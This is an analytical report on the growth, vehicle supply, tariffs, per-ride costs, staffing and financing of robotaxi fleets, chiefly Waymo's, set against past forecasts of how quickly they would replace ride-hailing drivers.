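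### Zoox and the Uber, Nuro and Lucid plan

Amazon's Zoox builds its own vehicles, which have no steering wheel, and started charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. A recall in December 2025 covered 332 Zoox vehicles, including ones in testing, so Zoox had about a tenth as many vehicles as Waymo.

Uber plans to put at least 20,000 robotaxis on its app with Lucid, an electric-car maker, and Nuro, which makes self-driving software. When the companies announced the plan in July 2025, they expected to launch in a first city in 2026. They now expect to launch in early 2027. The original schedule spread the 20,000 cars over six years, or about 3,300 a year, while Waymo hopes to add 16,000 in 14 months. Even if all goes well, the plan will add few cars before 2028.

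### The fleets side by side

| Operator | Cars | Date | Main places | Does the count include cars with a safety driver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 | October 2026 | 15 US cities | Only cars in testing |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | September 30, 2026 | Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai | Probably; the company gives no split |
| WeRide | More than 2,300 | October 31, 2026 | Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi, Dubai | Probably; the company gives no split |
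| Apollo Go | 1,600 to 3,000 (estimate) | Third quarter of 2026 | 30 cities, some only for testing | Yes |
| Tesla | 811 | October 21, 2026 | Texas only | No |
| Zoox | 332 | December 2025 | Las Vegas, San Francisco | Yes, in testing |
| Uber, Nuro and Lucid | None open to the public | October 2026 | Launch expected in early 2027 | Not applicable |

These add up to about 12,000 to 13,000 cars, half to two-thirds more than the 8,000 at the end of 2025. The world fleet was therefore doubling every 14 to 18 months, more slowly than in 2025. Waymo's fleet grew only about 30% over the same ten months. The other companies' fleets together grew by at least 60%, but part of that growth may be cars that still have a paid safety driver.

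Growth was also slower than forecast. In January, the research firm BloombergNEF predicted 18,500 robotaxis worldwide in 2026, according to Robeco's *Robot on board*. To reach that number by the end of December, operators would have had to add more cars in two months than in the previous ten.

The IEA cites estimates of 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis in 2035. Growing from 8,000 to the low end would mean doubling about every 19 months for ten years, and reaching the high end would mean doubling every 14 months. The 2026 pace is fast enough for that, but operators would have to keep it up with fleets a hundred times larger.

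### What several operators change

A second fast-growing company can shorten the time it takes for robotaxis to become common, even if the first has slowed. Suppose one company has 4,000 cars and doubles its fleet every 18 months, while another has 1,000 and doubles every six. After 18 months each has 8,000, and the combined fleet has grown from 5,000 to 16,000, doubling about every 11 months. Applying the larger company's growth rate to the combined fleet would have predicted only about 10,000 cars.

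If the second company then had to stop, half of the cars would disappear at once, and the first would need another 18 months to replace them. Human drivers would get many of the lost rides back if enough of them were still working. A smaller shutdown happened in 2023, when Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, pulled its cars off the road across the US after an accident in San Francisco.

Waymo, Tesla and Zoox are the operators that matter for American ride-hailing drivers, and Nuro may join them from 2027. Chinese fleets speed up global growth but take no rides from drivers in the US, where federal rules bar Chinese self-driving software from new cars starting with the 2027 model year.

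Tesla's growth adds less in the US than its car count suggests, because Tesla operates mostly where Waymo already does. Waymo serves seven of the eight areas where Tesla's cars run without an employee, and the eighth, Fort Worth, is next to Dallas. Some of Tesla's riders would otherwise have taken a Waymo car. Drivers in Austin and Dallas may therefore lose rides much sooner than the national average, which includes cities with no robotaxis.

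The operators are also not fully independent of one another. Waymo, WeRide, Pony.ai, Apollo Go and Nuro all use Uber to find riders in some cities or plan to, so a change in Uber's strategy could slow several of them together. Some are also short of money. WeRide's cash and short-term investments fell from 7.1 billion yuan to 4.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026). At that rate, the remaining money would last about 17 months. WeRide's finance chief says the company has enough for more than four years, which would require it to spend far less or earn far more.

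## What doubling-time extrapolations assume

Most claims that robotaxis will replace ride-hailing drivers within a decade are extrapolated from Waymo's past growth. The resulting timelines range from under four years to almost twelve, depending on which months of Waymo's record the forecaster uses.

### The formula

If rides grow by the same percentage every month, they double at regular intervals. Call the doubling time T. After t months, N1 rides a week have become N2, where

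N2 = N1 × 2^(t/T)

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the doubling time:

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N2/N1)

Waymo's weekly rides rose tenfold in 22 months, from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. The doubling time T is 22 × ln 2 / ln 10, where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 22 × 0.693 / 2.303 = 6.6 months.

The same equation gives the time needed to grow from N rides to a target of M:

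t = T × ln(M/N) / ln 2

The part after T is the number of doublings between N and M.

A doubling time is calculated from only the first and last figures, so it hides uneven growth. According to the monthly California counts in *Visualizing Waymo's Rise In Ridership*, a repost of the state regulator's data, rides doubled about every 7 months from November 2023 to April 2024, every 2.6 months from April to September 2024, and every 6.3 months over the next half-year. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, links the mid-2024 burst, when rides rose by as much as 50% in a month, to Waymo's opening in Los Angeles and the end of its San Francisco waiting list. Any period that includes the burst has a short doubling time, but the end of the waiting list was a one-time event.

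### From 500,000 rides a week to 60 million

Americans take roughly 50 to 75 million ride-hailing trips a week, and 60 million is a convenient middle figure. That is 120 times Waymo's volume in March 2026. Seven doublings would multiply the volume by 128, so the exact number is 6.9. The table multiplies 6.9 by four doubling times from different parts of Waymo's record:

| Stretch of the record extended | Doubling time | Time to 60 million rides a week | Date |
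|---|---|---|---|
| US, May 2024 to March 2026 | 6.6 months | 3.8 years | Early 2030 |
| US, April 2025 to March 2026 | 11 months | 6.3 years | Mid-2032 |
| California, September 2025 to April 2026 | 15 months | 8.6 years | Late 2034 |
| California, September 2025 to September 2026 | 20 months | 11.5 years | Late 2037 |

The projected date depends much more on the doubling time than on the size of the market. Raising the target from 50 to 75 million rides a week adds 0.6 of a doubling, or about six months at the 11-month pace, while a 10% error in the doubling time changes the time needed to reach any target by 10%. For robotaxis to provide 60 million rides a week within ten years of March 2026, the doubling time has to average less than 17 months. For half the market, it has to average less than 20 months.

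Waymo is already behind all four projections. It gave 500,000 rides a week in March 2026. By September, a 6.6-month doubling time would have raised that to about 940,000, an 11-month one to about 730,000, and even a 20-month one to 616,000. The actual number was probably between 500,000 and 600,000. The summer freeway pause explains some of the shortfall, so six months is too short a test to reject the slower projections, but the 6.6-month one is badly wrong.

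### The same target in cars

Providing 60 million rides a week, or 8.6 million a day, would take about 430,000 robotaxis at 20 rides per car per day. That is 107 times the roughly 4,000 Waymo had in October. The number falls to about 360,000 at the 24 rides a day its Californian cars provide, and rises to 570,000 at the 15 estimated for other states.

Growing from 4,000 cars to 430,000 takes 6.7 doublings. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet grew at a rate that would double it every 18 months. At that pace, it would reach 430,000 cars in ten years.

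In an exponential projection, half of the 430,000 cars would arrive during the last doubling. If that doubling took 11 months, factories would have to build nearly 20,000 robotaxis a month, while Waymo's fleet grew by about 130 a month in the first half of 2026. Tesla's Texas plant, which has equipment to build 125,000 Cybercabs a year, would need 21 months to build those cars.

### Where the projection can break

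Exponential growth requires something that makes monthly additions increase as the business grows. For Waymo, more cars mean shorter waits, which attract riders, and a larger business can borrow more to buy cars. Yet while Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, the average number added each month grew by only about a third, from 16,700 over the first three months to 22,700 over the last eleven.

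One explanation is that some of the limits on Waymo do not depend on its size. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company was waiting for a delayed decision by California's regulator. Until the decision came, Waymo could not expand into new parts of the state or charge Californians for rides in its new car, the Ojai, so each Ojai that carried riders there added to the fleet but not to paid rides. The regulator approved the expansion in mid-August.

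The second assumption is that each car keeps providing the same number of rides. Part of Waymo's early growth came from cars getting busier. Abdelhalim analysed 13.8 million California trips and found that passengers were aboard for 36% of miles in August 2023 and 55–57% from mid-2025. Over the same period, the empty distance per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8, and by the end of 2025 a car waited only about 18 minutes between trips.

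Waymo cannot repeat those gains many times. The share of miles with a passenger stopped rising in 2025, when the empty share was 43–45%, close to the more than 40% that Abdelhalim cites for Uber and Lyft drivers. The empty share rose again in the third quarter of 2026. Unless cars get busier, rides can grow only as fast as the fleet, or more slowly if cars get less busy.

A national projection also assumes that the next cities will resemble the first ones. San Francisco and Los Angeles are large, dense markets where Waymo had long waiting lists, and California still provides about two-thirds of its rides. *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*, a blog post, puts Uber and Lyft's trips in the state at 300 to 320 million a year, or about 6 million a week. Waymo gave 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 6% as many. If it took all 6 million, it would have only a tenth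 of the 60 million weekly rides nationwide, so nine-tenths of the growth has to happen in states where Waymo has few cars and each seems to give fewer rides.

The market will not stay at 60 million, either. If it grows by 5% a year, the 11-month projection reaches the market's size five months later, and the 20-month projection a year and a half later. Pueyo notes that robotaxis can also enlarge the market. If a third of robotaxi rides were new, 60 million robotaxi rides would replace only 40 million human-driven ones, leaving drivers with the other 20 million.

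Finally, the formula puts no ceiling on growth, but regulators can impose one overnight. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways, and the company paused freeway driving across the country. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Those five, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, had about four-fifths of Waymo's cars, by the city estimates that Herger reprinted. Growth does not protect a company from this kind of stop, because all its cars run similar software and one fault can affect the whole fleet.

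### Exponential, linear and logistic curves

Three simple curves can describe a growing service. In exponential growth, rides rise by the same percentage each month. In linear growth, they rise by the same number. Logistic growth starts out looking exponential and slows as it nears a ceiling. If N is the current number of rides, K the ceiling and r the starting growth rate, then

growth per month = r × N × (1 − N/K)

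The term in brackets slows growth as N approaches K. When N is 1% of K, growth is 1% slower than exponential. At 10% of K it is 10% slower, and at half of K it is half as fast. Logistic and exponential growth are therefore nearly identical early on, and ordinary monthly noise from holidays, protests and new cities hides the small difference.

Saturation of the US ride-hailing market does not explain Waymo's slowdown. Robotaxis provide about 1% of US ride-hailing trips, so a logistic curve with the whole market as its ceiling would have slowed Waymo's growth by only about 1%. Instead, the doubling time rose from three months to at least eleven. Growth must be limited by something more immediate, such as the number of cars, the service areas, the price or the permits.

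The ceiling still affects the date. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at about the time the matching exponential curve would reach all of it. With a ceiling of 60 million rides and a starting doubling time of 11 months, robotaxis would provide half of those rides after 6.3 years and 90% after 9.2. With a starting doubling time of 15 months, reaching 90% would take 12.6 years. Reaching 90% within a decade requires a starting doubling time under 12 months.

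Waymo's ride figures up to March 2026 fit a straight line at least as well as an exponential curve, but a straight line implies far slower growth. From April 2025 to March 2026, weekly rides grew by 22,700 a month, and at that rate they would take 218 years to reach 60 million a week. Few people would forecast that, since Waymo plans to add thousands of cars.

California's monthly data make it possible to test the three curves on a past date. Suppose a forecaster in spring 2025 had used rides per week in March 2024 (18,900), September 2024 (82,600) and March 2025 (159,900). The exponential forecast repeats the percentage growth of the last six months, and the linear forecast repeats the number of rides added. For the logistic curve, three equally spaced points a, b and c determine the ceiling exactly:

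K = (2abc − b²(a + c)) / (ac − b²)

With these figures, K comes to about 190,000 rides a week.

| Curve | Forecast for September 2025 | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 309,000 | 1,159,000 |
| Linear | 237,000 | 392,000 |
| Logistic | 185,000 | 190,000 |
| What happened | 238,000 | 357,000 |

The straight-line forecast was almost exact after six months. After eighteen months it was 10% too high, and the exponential forecast was more than three times too high. The logistic curve was the only one that passed through all three starting points, but ridership exceeded its ceiling within weeks. Waymo gave 876,000 rides in California in May 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo at Nearly 1 Million Paid Trips a Month in California* (2025). That is 198,000 a week, already above the curve's ceiling.

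A logistic fit fails this way because a temporary slowdown looks the same as the approach to a ceiling. Waymo had grown unusually fast in the summer of 2024, so over the next six months its growth seemed to be leveling off. Waymo then expanded its service, and the estimated ceiling rose.

The same calculation with figures for September 2024, 2025 and 2026 gives a ceiling of about 400,000 rides a week. This ceiling deserves as little trust as the earlier one, because it would mean that Waymo stops growing at less than 7% of California's ride-hailing market, just after the state let it expand to 18 counties.

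For September 2027, the three curves give 535,000 rides a week (exponential), 476,000 (linear) and 391,000 (logistic), so one more year of data should begin to show which fits best, unless there is a long pause. Ten years out, they give 20.6 million, 1.5 million and 400,000. The exponential figure is more than three times the number of rides Uber and Lyft now provide in the state, so growth has to fall below that curve at some point, but the data cannot yet show when.

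### Extrapolations people made, and how they turned out

*AGI is easier than robotaxis*, an August 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning software able to replace any remote worker, might arrive before robotaxis. The post counted robotaxis as having arrived once they gave a million ordinary rides a day with no human ready to take over. In the comments, the writer called robotaxi growth "pretty underwhelming", but admitted to having no data and said that tenfold or even twofold growth a year would be persuasive.

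Another user then posted a chart, credited to Matthew Barnett and Jess Riedl, of the total miles driven by Cruise, Waymo's main rival at the time. In it, the total grew about tenfold a year. The contributor concluded that the million rides a day would come "sometime in 2025".

At the end of 2025 Waymo was giving at most 450,000 rides a week, and Baidu's Apollo Go had reported a little over 250,000 a week that October. Together they were giving about 100,000 rides a day, a tenth of the forecast.

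The forecast was optimistic even if tenfold annual growth had continued. Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in August 2023, and a million a day is 700 times as many. At tenfold annual growth, Waymo would take almost three years to reach a million a day, until about mid-2026. Its rides actually grew about fivefold a year from August 2023 to December 2025. Over those 28 months, that multiplied rides by 45, while tenfold annual growth would have multiplied them by more than 200.

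Cumulative miles were also a poor series to extrapolate, because a fleet that drives the same distance every month still doubles its total in its second year.

The chart also could not show what Cruise's growth cost. A later comment in the thread quoted *New York Times* figures that General Motors was spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, which employed 1.5 workers per car, and that those workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Growth funded this way lasts only as long as the owner keeps paying. Cruise stopped operating in late 2023 after an accident, and driverless taxis in California then carried passengers for less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*.

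Another commenter extended the Cruise trend to nearly a trillion cumulative miles by the end of 2027, a third of what Americans drive in a year, but called the projection "wildly speculative". Cruise no longer runs robotaxis. Waymo passed 300 million miles in October 2026 and would have to multiply that by more than 3,000 in 14 months to reach the projected total.

A year after the LessWrong exchange, Waymo announced 100,000 rides a week, and Lee (2024) published *Waymo is growing exponentially*. Rides had just doubled in three months, which was strong evidence at the time, but August 2024 fell in the middle of an unusual burst of growth that summer. If rides had kept doubling every three months, Waymo would have been giving 8 million a week by March 2026, 16 times the real figure. Extrapolating from the average growth rate over the whole preceding year gives nearly 4 million, still eight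 times too many. Lee was right that growth would continue, since rides rose fivefold between August 2024 and March 2026, but the doubling time lengthened to about eight months.

Lee's claim in his article's subtitle that Waymo's difficulties were becoming matters of "economics and logistics rather than technology" has held up better, and it fits the nearly straight-line growth since then.

In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* also described Waymo's growth as exponential, in an article summarised in Slashdot's *Waymo Set To Double To 20 Million Rides* (2025). The article reported that California rides rose by only about 2% in both January and February, then by 27% in March, and presented this as a dramatic return to fast growth. Most of that contrast arises because February has only 28 days. Rides per day rose 2% in January, 13% in February and 14% in March, so growth recovered a month earlier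 and much less suddenly.

The newspaper also expected Waymo to go from 10 million total rides to 20 million by the end of 2025, and it did, with 15 million rides that year on top of about 5 million before. But this is weak evidence about the shape of the growth curve, because Waymo would have reached about 18 million even if it had stayed at 250,000 rides a week from late May.

Robin Stewart's February 2025 blog post, *Autonomous vehicle timeline*, covers all driving, not just taxis. Stewart estimated that Waymo's cars drove 27 million miles in 2024 and assumed that this was a quarter of all autonomous miles in the US. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles that year, so about one mile in 30,000 was autonomous. Going from that share to nearly all driving takes 15 doublings, more than twice as many as ride-hailing needs.

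Stewart estimated that autonomous miles would approach the total around 2034 if they tripled every year, the rate Stewart calculated for Waymo between 2014 and 2019. If they grew 75% a year, Waymo's average from 2014 to 2024, it would take until about 2044. Tripling slightly overstates Waymo's early growth, because Stewart's own figures, from 100,000 miles to about 8 million in five years, give a factor of 2.4 a year. That would move the earlier date to about 2036.

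From 2024 to 2026, Waymo's yearly mileage has so far grown about 2.4-fold a year, which is between Stewart's two rates. Its website gave a total of over 40 million miles when Stewart wrote, and Oh reported 171 million at the end of 2025. The cars therefore drove up to 130 million miles in 2025, nearly five times Stewart's estimate for 2024. They drove about the same distance in the first ten months of 2026, a yearly pace only a fifth higher than in 2025. Extrapolating from growth in 2025 alone would give a date before 2034, while using only 2026 would give one after 2044.

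Pueyo, writing when Waymo gave 450,000 rides a week, was the least impressed of these forecasters. He wrote that growth over the previous year had been "approximately linear" and that a company in Waymo's position should be growing exponentially. His description was accurate, and growth has since been even slower. Extending a straight line from 250,000 weekly rides in April 2025 through 450,000 in December gives 525,000 in March 2026 and 675,000 in September. Waymo announced 500,000 in March and was probably still under 600,000 in September.

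Pueyo still expected growth to accelerate, because he thought competition from Tesla would force Waymo to expand faster. He disclosed that he had bought Tesla stock while writing the article. Tesla started driverless rides in several cities in 2026, but Waymo's growth slowed.

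## Building, paying for and running the cars

Waymo buys electric vehicles from carmakers and adds its own sensors and computers. Its fleet can therefore grow only as fast as it can obtain the vehicles, equip them and pay for them.

### From base vehicle to robotaxi

Workers install the cameras, radar, lidar and computer on each base vehicle at a factory in Mesa, Arizona, near Phoenix, which Waymo runs with the car-parts maker Magna. They then check the hardware and software, according to Automotive Dive. A car meant for Phoenix drives itself out of the factory and can pick up its first passenger within 30 minutes, according to Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025). Cars for other cities can enter service a few hours after they reach the local depot.

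Waymo said in that 2025 post that the plant could build tens of thousands of cars a year at full capacity. In May 2026 it was still "scaling" towards that number, according to Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026). The fleet was then growing by about 130 cars a month, or 1,600 a year.

Most of Waymo's cars are Jaguar I-PACE electric SUVs. Jaguar made its last delivery in early 2025, and Waymo planned to fit out the remaining 2,000 or more through 2026. InsideEVs reported in January 2026 that about 1,000 were still to come. Adding those to the 3,067 cars in the December 2025 recall gives roughly 4,000, the size of the fleet in October. Waymo has probably almost run out of I-PACEs, so further growth depends on two newer models.

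The first is the Ojai, an electric van built in Ningbo by Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Waymo began charging for Ojai rides in Phoenix in July 2026 and opened the van to all its riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August. The Ojai has 13 cameras instead of the I-PACE's 29 and four lidars instead of five, which cuts the number of sensors by 42%, according to Electrek. When it started running the system without a human driver, Waymo (2026) explained that it could drop cameras because each new one has a higher resolution, and that lidar has become cheaper across the car industry. Electrek also reports that the van is easier to clean, faster to charge and simpler to repair.

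The second is the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which will use the same generation of Waymo's equipment. Hyundai will build it in Georgia, and Waymo has ordered 50,000 over several years. Shipments were not due to begin until the last quarter of 2026. FutureSearch expects the first paid ride around July 2027, and gives an 80% chance that it falls between April 2027 and January 2028.

### What a finished car costs

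Published prices for robotaxis often mix the price of the base vehicle with the cost of the finished car. FutureSearch, for example, compares an equipped I-PACE at $150,000 to $200,000 with an Ojai base vehicle at about $32,000. The Ojai looks five times cheaper, but its price excludes the self-driving equipment and the import tariff.

| Cost per car | Jaguar I-PACE | Zeekr Ojai |
|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle | About $75,000 | $32,000 to $38,000 |
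| US tariff | Not listed separately | $33,000 to $48,000 |
| Waymo's equipment | $120,000 to $130,000 | $20,000 to $85,000 |
| Finished car, published estimates | $150,000 to more than $200,000 | $100,000 to $125,000 |

Estimates differ most on the cost of the equipment. Electrek reports that Waymo's target for the Ojai is under $20,000 a car. Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises a *Forbes* investigation, gives about $25,000. Sherwood News, relying on earlier Morgan Stanley estimates, gives $85,000.

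The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* reports that Morgan Stanley puts the Ojai's total cost at about $125,000. A $38,000 van plus $85,000 of equipment comes to $123,000, so the bank seems to have left out the tariff. If its equipment figure is right, the tariff would raise the cost to between $162,000 and $171,000 and erase most of the saving over the I-PACE. If Waymo has reached its own target for equipment cost, the van would cost between $97,000 and $106,000, including the tariff.

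The IEA's figure of $70,000 for a Waymo car is lower than any total that includes the tariff. For 2026, $125,000 is a reasonable working figure because it is near the middle of the possible range, but the true cost could be $40,000 higher or lower.

### Tariffs and import rules

Waymo had imported more than 3,200 Zeekr vans by the start of August 2026, over 2,600 of them that year. Carscoops puts the tariff at 127.5%, which raises the price of a $38,000 van to about $86,500. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) uses 102.5%, for a total of about $78,000, and AutoTechInsight, a trade-news service, gives the same rate. The 25-point difference equals the general tariff the Trump administration placed on imported cars in 2025, so the lower rate may omit it. At these rates, Waymo paid between $100 million and $126 million in tariffs on the 2,600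 vans.

The tariff makes each van expensive, but a separate federal rule could have kept the vans out altogether. The rule, which the US Commerce Department finalized in January 2025, effectively bans connected vehicles (cars that exchange data with the outside world) from China. Waymo had supported the rule and said it expected no effect on the Zeekr van, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo says its china made next gen robotaxi is still a go*.

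Waymo can comply because Zeekr ships the vans as "gliders", without sensors, computers or the equipment that would send data, and Waymo adds its own in Mesa. The rule covers Chinese electronics and software, so a Chinese body, battery and motor can still enter.

Two senators want to close that route. At a hearing in February, Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Waymo's safety chief that the company seemed to be "getting in bed with China". He and the Democrat Elissa Slotkin then introduced the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban imports of vehicles linked to China. If the ban covers the vehicle itself, removing the electronics would no longer make it legal to import. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026).

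The bill may not pass in that form. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, warned that it needs substantial revision before it can become law (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). Reason's *A bill to crack down on Chinese cars could shut Mercedes-Benz out* (2026) argues that it could exclude even the German carmaker, in which Chinese investors hold large stakes. A narrower bill might spare Mercedes and still stop the Ojai, because a Chinese company builds it in China. The government could also amend the existing rule without waiting for Congress.

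FutureSearch estimates a 48% chance of federal action against Ojai imports before the end of June 2027, up from its May 2026 estimate of 15%. Its central estimate for the first paid Ioniq 5 ride is just after that date. A ban in early 2027 could therefore leave Waymo with no new base vehicles for several months, apart from those already in the country.

A shortage of base vehicles did not hold back Waymo's fleet in the summer of 2026. In August, only "more than 100" of its Ojai vans were in service, according to Carscoops, so about 3,100 others in the country were in testing, in storage or waiting for equipment. This was partly because California had not yet allowed Waymo to charge for rides in them.

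The supply of cars could hold back Waymo's growth in 2027. Waymo imported about 370 vans a month from January to July 2026. At that pace, it would have brought in about 9,500 by the end of 2027. With roughly 4,000 I-PACEs, the fleet would total about 13,500 cars, about 6,500 short of the 20,000 Waymo reportedly plans. Hyundai would have to supply the difference in its first full year of deliveries, or Zeekr would have to ship about twice as many vans a month.

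### What one ride costs

An Ojai that costs $125,000, lasts five years and makes 20 trips a day, close to Waymo's recent average, would give 36,500 rides. Each ride would have to cover $3.42 of the purchase price.

Interest adds to that cost. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* that Waymo's first loan, in October 2026, has an interest rate 5.25 percentage points above a benchmark. The benchmark is near 4%, so the rate is about 9%. Waymo would owe on average half the car's price over the five years, so interest comes to about $5,600 a year per car, or 77 cents a ride.

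Other costs depend on distance. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 8.2 miles for each ride, with a passenger aboard for 4.25 of them. At 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile and 25 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 82 cents a ride. Repairs and tyres, at 10 cents a mile, also cost 82 cents a ride.

Waymo doesn't publish the remaining costs, so the calculation needs round numbers:

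| Item | Assumption | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Car | $125,000 over five years | $3.42 |
| Interest | 9% on half the price | $0.77 |
| Electricity | 8.2 miles at 10 cents | $0.82 |
| Repairs and tyres | 8.2 miles at 10 cents | $0.82 |
| Cleaning and plugging in | One $240 shift for every six cars a day | $2.00 |
| Depot space and chargers | $15 per car per day | $0.75 |
| Insurance | $8,000 per car per year | $1.10 |
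| Remote staff | 4 stops per 100 rides | $0.32 |
| Card fees and customer support | | $1.00 |
| **Total** | | **$11.00** |

That is $1.34 for each mile the car drives, close to Morgan Stanley's estimate of roughly $1.40 for Waymo. FutureSearch cites that estimate alongside the bank's 81 cents for Tesla. The same calculation with the Cybercab's $30,000 price gives 95 cents a mile, so most of the gap between the two companies could come from the price of the car. The two Waymo figures are comparable only if Morgan Stanley also counted empty miles. If its $1.40 covers only miles with a passenger, a 4.25-mile ride would cost about $6.

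Ride-hailing drivers also drive empty for more than 40% of their miles, so a 4.25-mile ride takes about 7.3 miles of driving. At 40 cents a mile for the car, $2 for insurance and $1 for card fees and support, the ride costs about $6 before the driver earns anything. A driver can complete about 2.5 of these short rides an hour. Matching the robotaxi's $11 a ride would leave $5 for the driver's time, or $12.50 an hour, so the robotaxi is cheaper than any driver who wants to earn more than that.

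| Change to the calculation | Cost per ride | Hourly pay at which a human driver costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11.00 | $12.50 |
| I-PACE at $200,000 | $13.50 | $19 |
| Car at $60,000 | $8.80 | $7 |
| 15 rides a day | $13.70 | $19 |
| 30 rides a day | $8.30 | $6 |
| 6.7 miles driven per ride | $10.60 | $11.50 |
| Half as many cleaning shifts | $10.00 | $10 |
| I-PACE with 15 rides a day | $17.00 | $28 |
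| $60,000 car with 30 rides a day | $6.90 | $2 |

Whether a robotaxi costs less than a human driver depends mostly on the price of the car and the number of rides it gives each day. An I-PACE at 15 rides a day, the rate estimated for states outside California, costs more than many human drivers would. A $60,000 car at 30 rides a day costs so little that almost nobody could live on the pay needed to compete with it. An Ojai at 20 rides a day falls between the two and is probably cheaper than a human driver in high-wage cities, but not everywhere.

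Empty miles seem to add less to the cost of a ride than their share of Waymo's driving suggests. Returning from 8.2 miles a ride to the second quarter's 6.7 would save only about 40 cents a ride in electricity, repairs and remote help. If a car wears out after 300,000 miles regardless of age, the saving grows to about a dollar, because empty miles then shorten its life. Under that assumption, giving each car more rides also saves less, and at 30 rides a day the cost per ride falls to about $9.50 instead of $8.30.

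Popular payback calculations are more optimistic. FutureSearch cites a rule from Contrary Research that a $125,000 robotaxi giving 30 rides a day pays for itself in a year, and concludes that a $32,000 one would take three or four months. The rule implies a profit of about $11.40 a ride before the cost of the car. At that profit and Waymo's 20 rides a day, the $125,000 car would take 18 months. The $32,000 figure is the price of a van with no equipment, so the three-to-four-month estimate doesn't apply to any robotaxi that could carry passengers.

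### The staff a fleet still needs

Robotaxis still need people to clean, charge and repair them, and to assist them remotely. The Californian filings measure only the remote assistance. Hubbard's total of 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about 1,760 a day, or 73 an hour.

If each stop takes a staff member three minutes, fewer than four people are busy at any moment on average. Waymo needs more than that on duty because requests come in bursts. Four times the average would be 15 people, and about 75 employees could cover those 15 posts around the clock. The rides they support would otherwise require about 4,100 full-time drivers. Even if each stop took ten minutes, Waymo would need only about 250 employees.

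If cars keep needing help as often per mile as they do now, 400,000 cars each driving 164 miles a day would stop for help about 320,000 times a day. Handling those stops would take roughly 13,000 employees on the same assumptions. Larger teams can work with less slack, since a burst of requests in one city often coincides with a quiet hour in another. But a power cut that puts out a city's traffic lights can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, and a company that staffs for the average would leave them blocking the road.

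Depots are likely to need many more people. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, notes that people have to vacuum the cars and plug them in. With one shift a day for every six cars, 400,000 cars would need about 105,000 full-time workers. The same fleet would provide 2.9 billion rides a year, which would otherwise take about 730,000 full-time drivers. That is about one depot job for every seven driving jobs, and the depot jobs would be in fewer places and have fixed hours.

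Having too many staff per car could easily undo the cost advantage. Cruise employed 1.5 workers per car in 2023. At $30 an hour, that many workers would cost Waymo about $13 a ride, more than the entire $11 calculated above. The assumptions behind the $11 figure come to about 0.3 depot and remote workers per car, which describes a well-run, mature fleet. A new city with a few dozen cars will need more people per car, because even a small depot has to be open day and night.

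### Who pays until the rides do

Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Alphabet was to provide $13 billion of it, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026), leaving about $3 billion for outside investors.

In October Waymo borrowed $5 billion, after initially seeking about $3 billion. The investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the loan. Before the increase, a source told the credit-news service Octus that the deal would be among the largest ever for a company whose operations lose money. The demand suggests that lenders expect either Waymo's business to grow or Alphabet to support it financially.

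The loan's interest margin of 5.25 points above the benchmark costs about $260 million a year, half of the roughly $520 million in yearly ride revenue that FutureSearch's estimate implies. With a 4% benchmark, total interest would be about $460 million a year.

Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.8 billion in the second. Waymo gave about 13 million rides in those six months, so the division lost about $300 for every Waymo ride. Waymo's own loss per ride is lower, because Other Bets also contains unrelated businesses, but Alphabet doesn't publish the split. FutureSearch forecasts that Other Bets will lose $8.2 billion over the whole year.

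Most of that loss must come from engineering, testing and preparing new cities, which cost about the same however many rides the cars give. If all $8.2 billion were a fixed cost, and each ride brought in $20 and cost $11 to provide, Waymo would need 910 million rides a year to cover it. That would take 125,000 cars, 30 times the present fleet, or 280,000 if the fare fell to $15. These figures are too high because the loss includes the division's other businesses, but even with half the fixed cost, Waymo would need outside money until it had at least 60,000 cars.

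Buying the cars is the easier part for now:

| Cost of each finished car | 20,000 cars | 400,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $1.2 billion | $24 billion |
| $125,000 | $2.5 billion | $50 billion |
| $170,000 | $3.4 billion | $68 billion |

Waymo has about 4,000 cars, so reaching 20,000 would take 16,000 more, which would cost about $2 billion at $125,000 each. The October loan is more than twice that amount, which leaves money for depots and chargers. Supply and permits are more likely than cash to stop Waymo from reaching 20,000 by the end of 2027.

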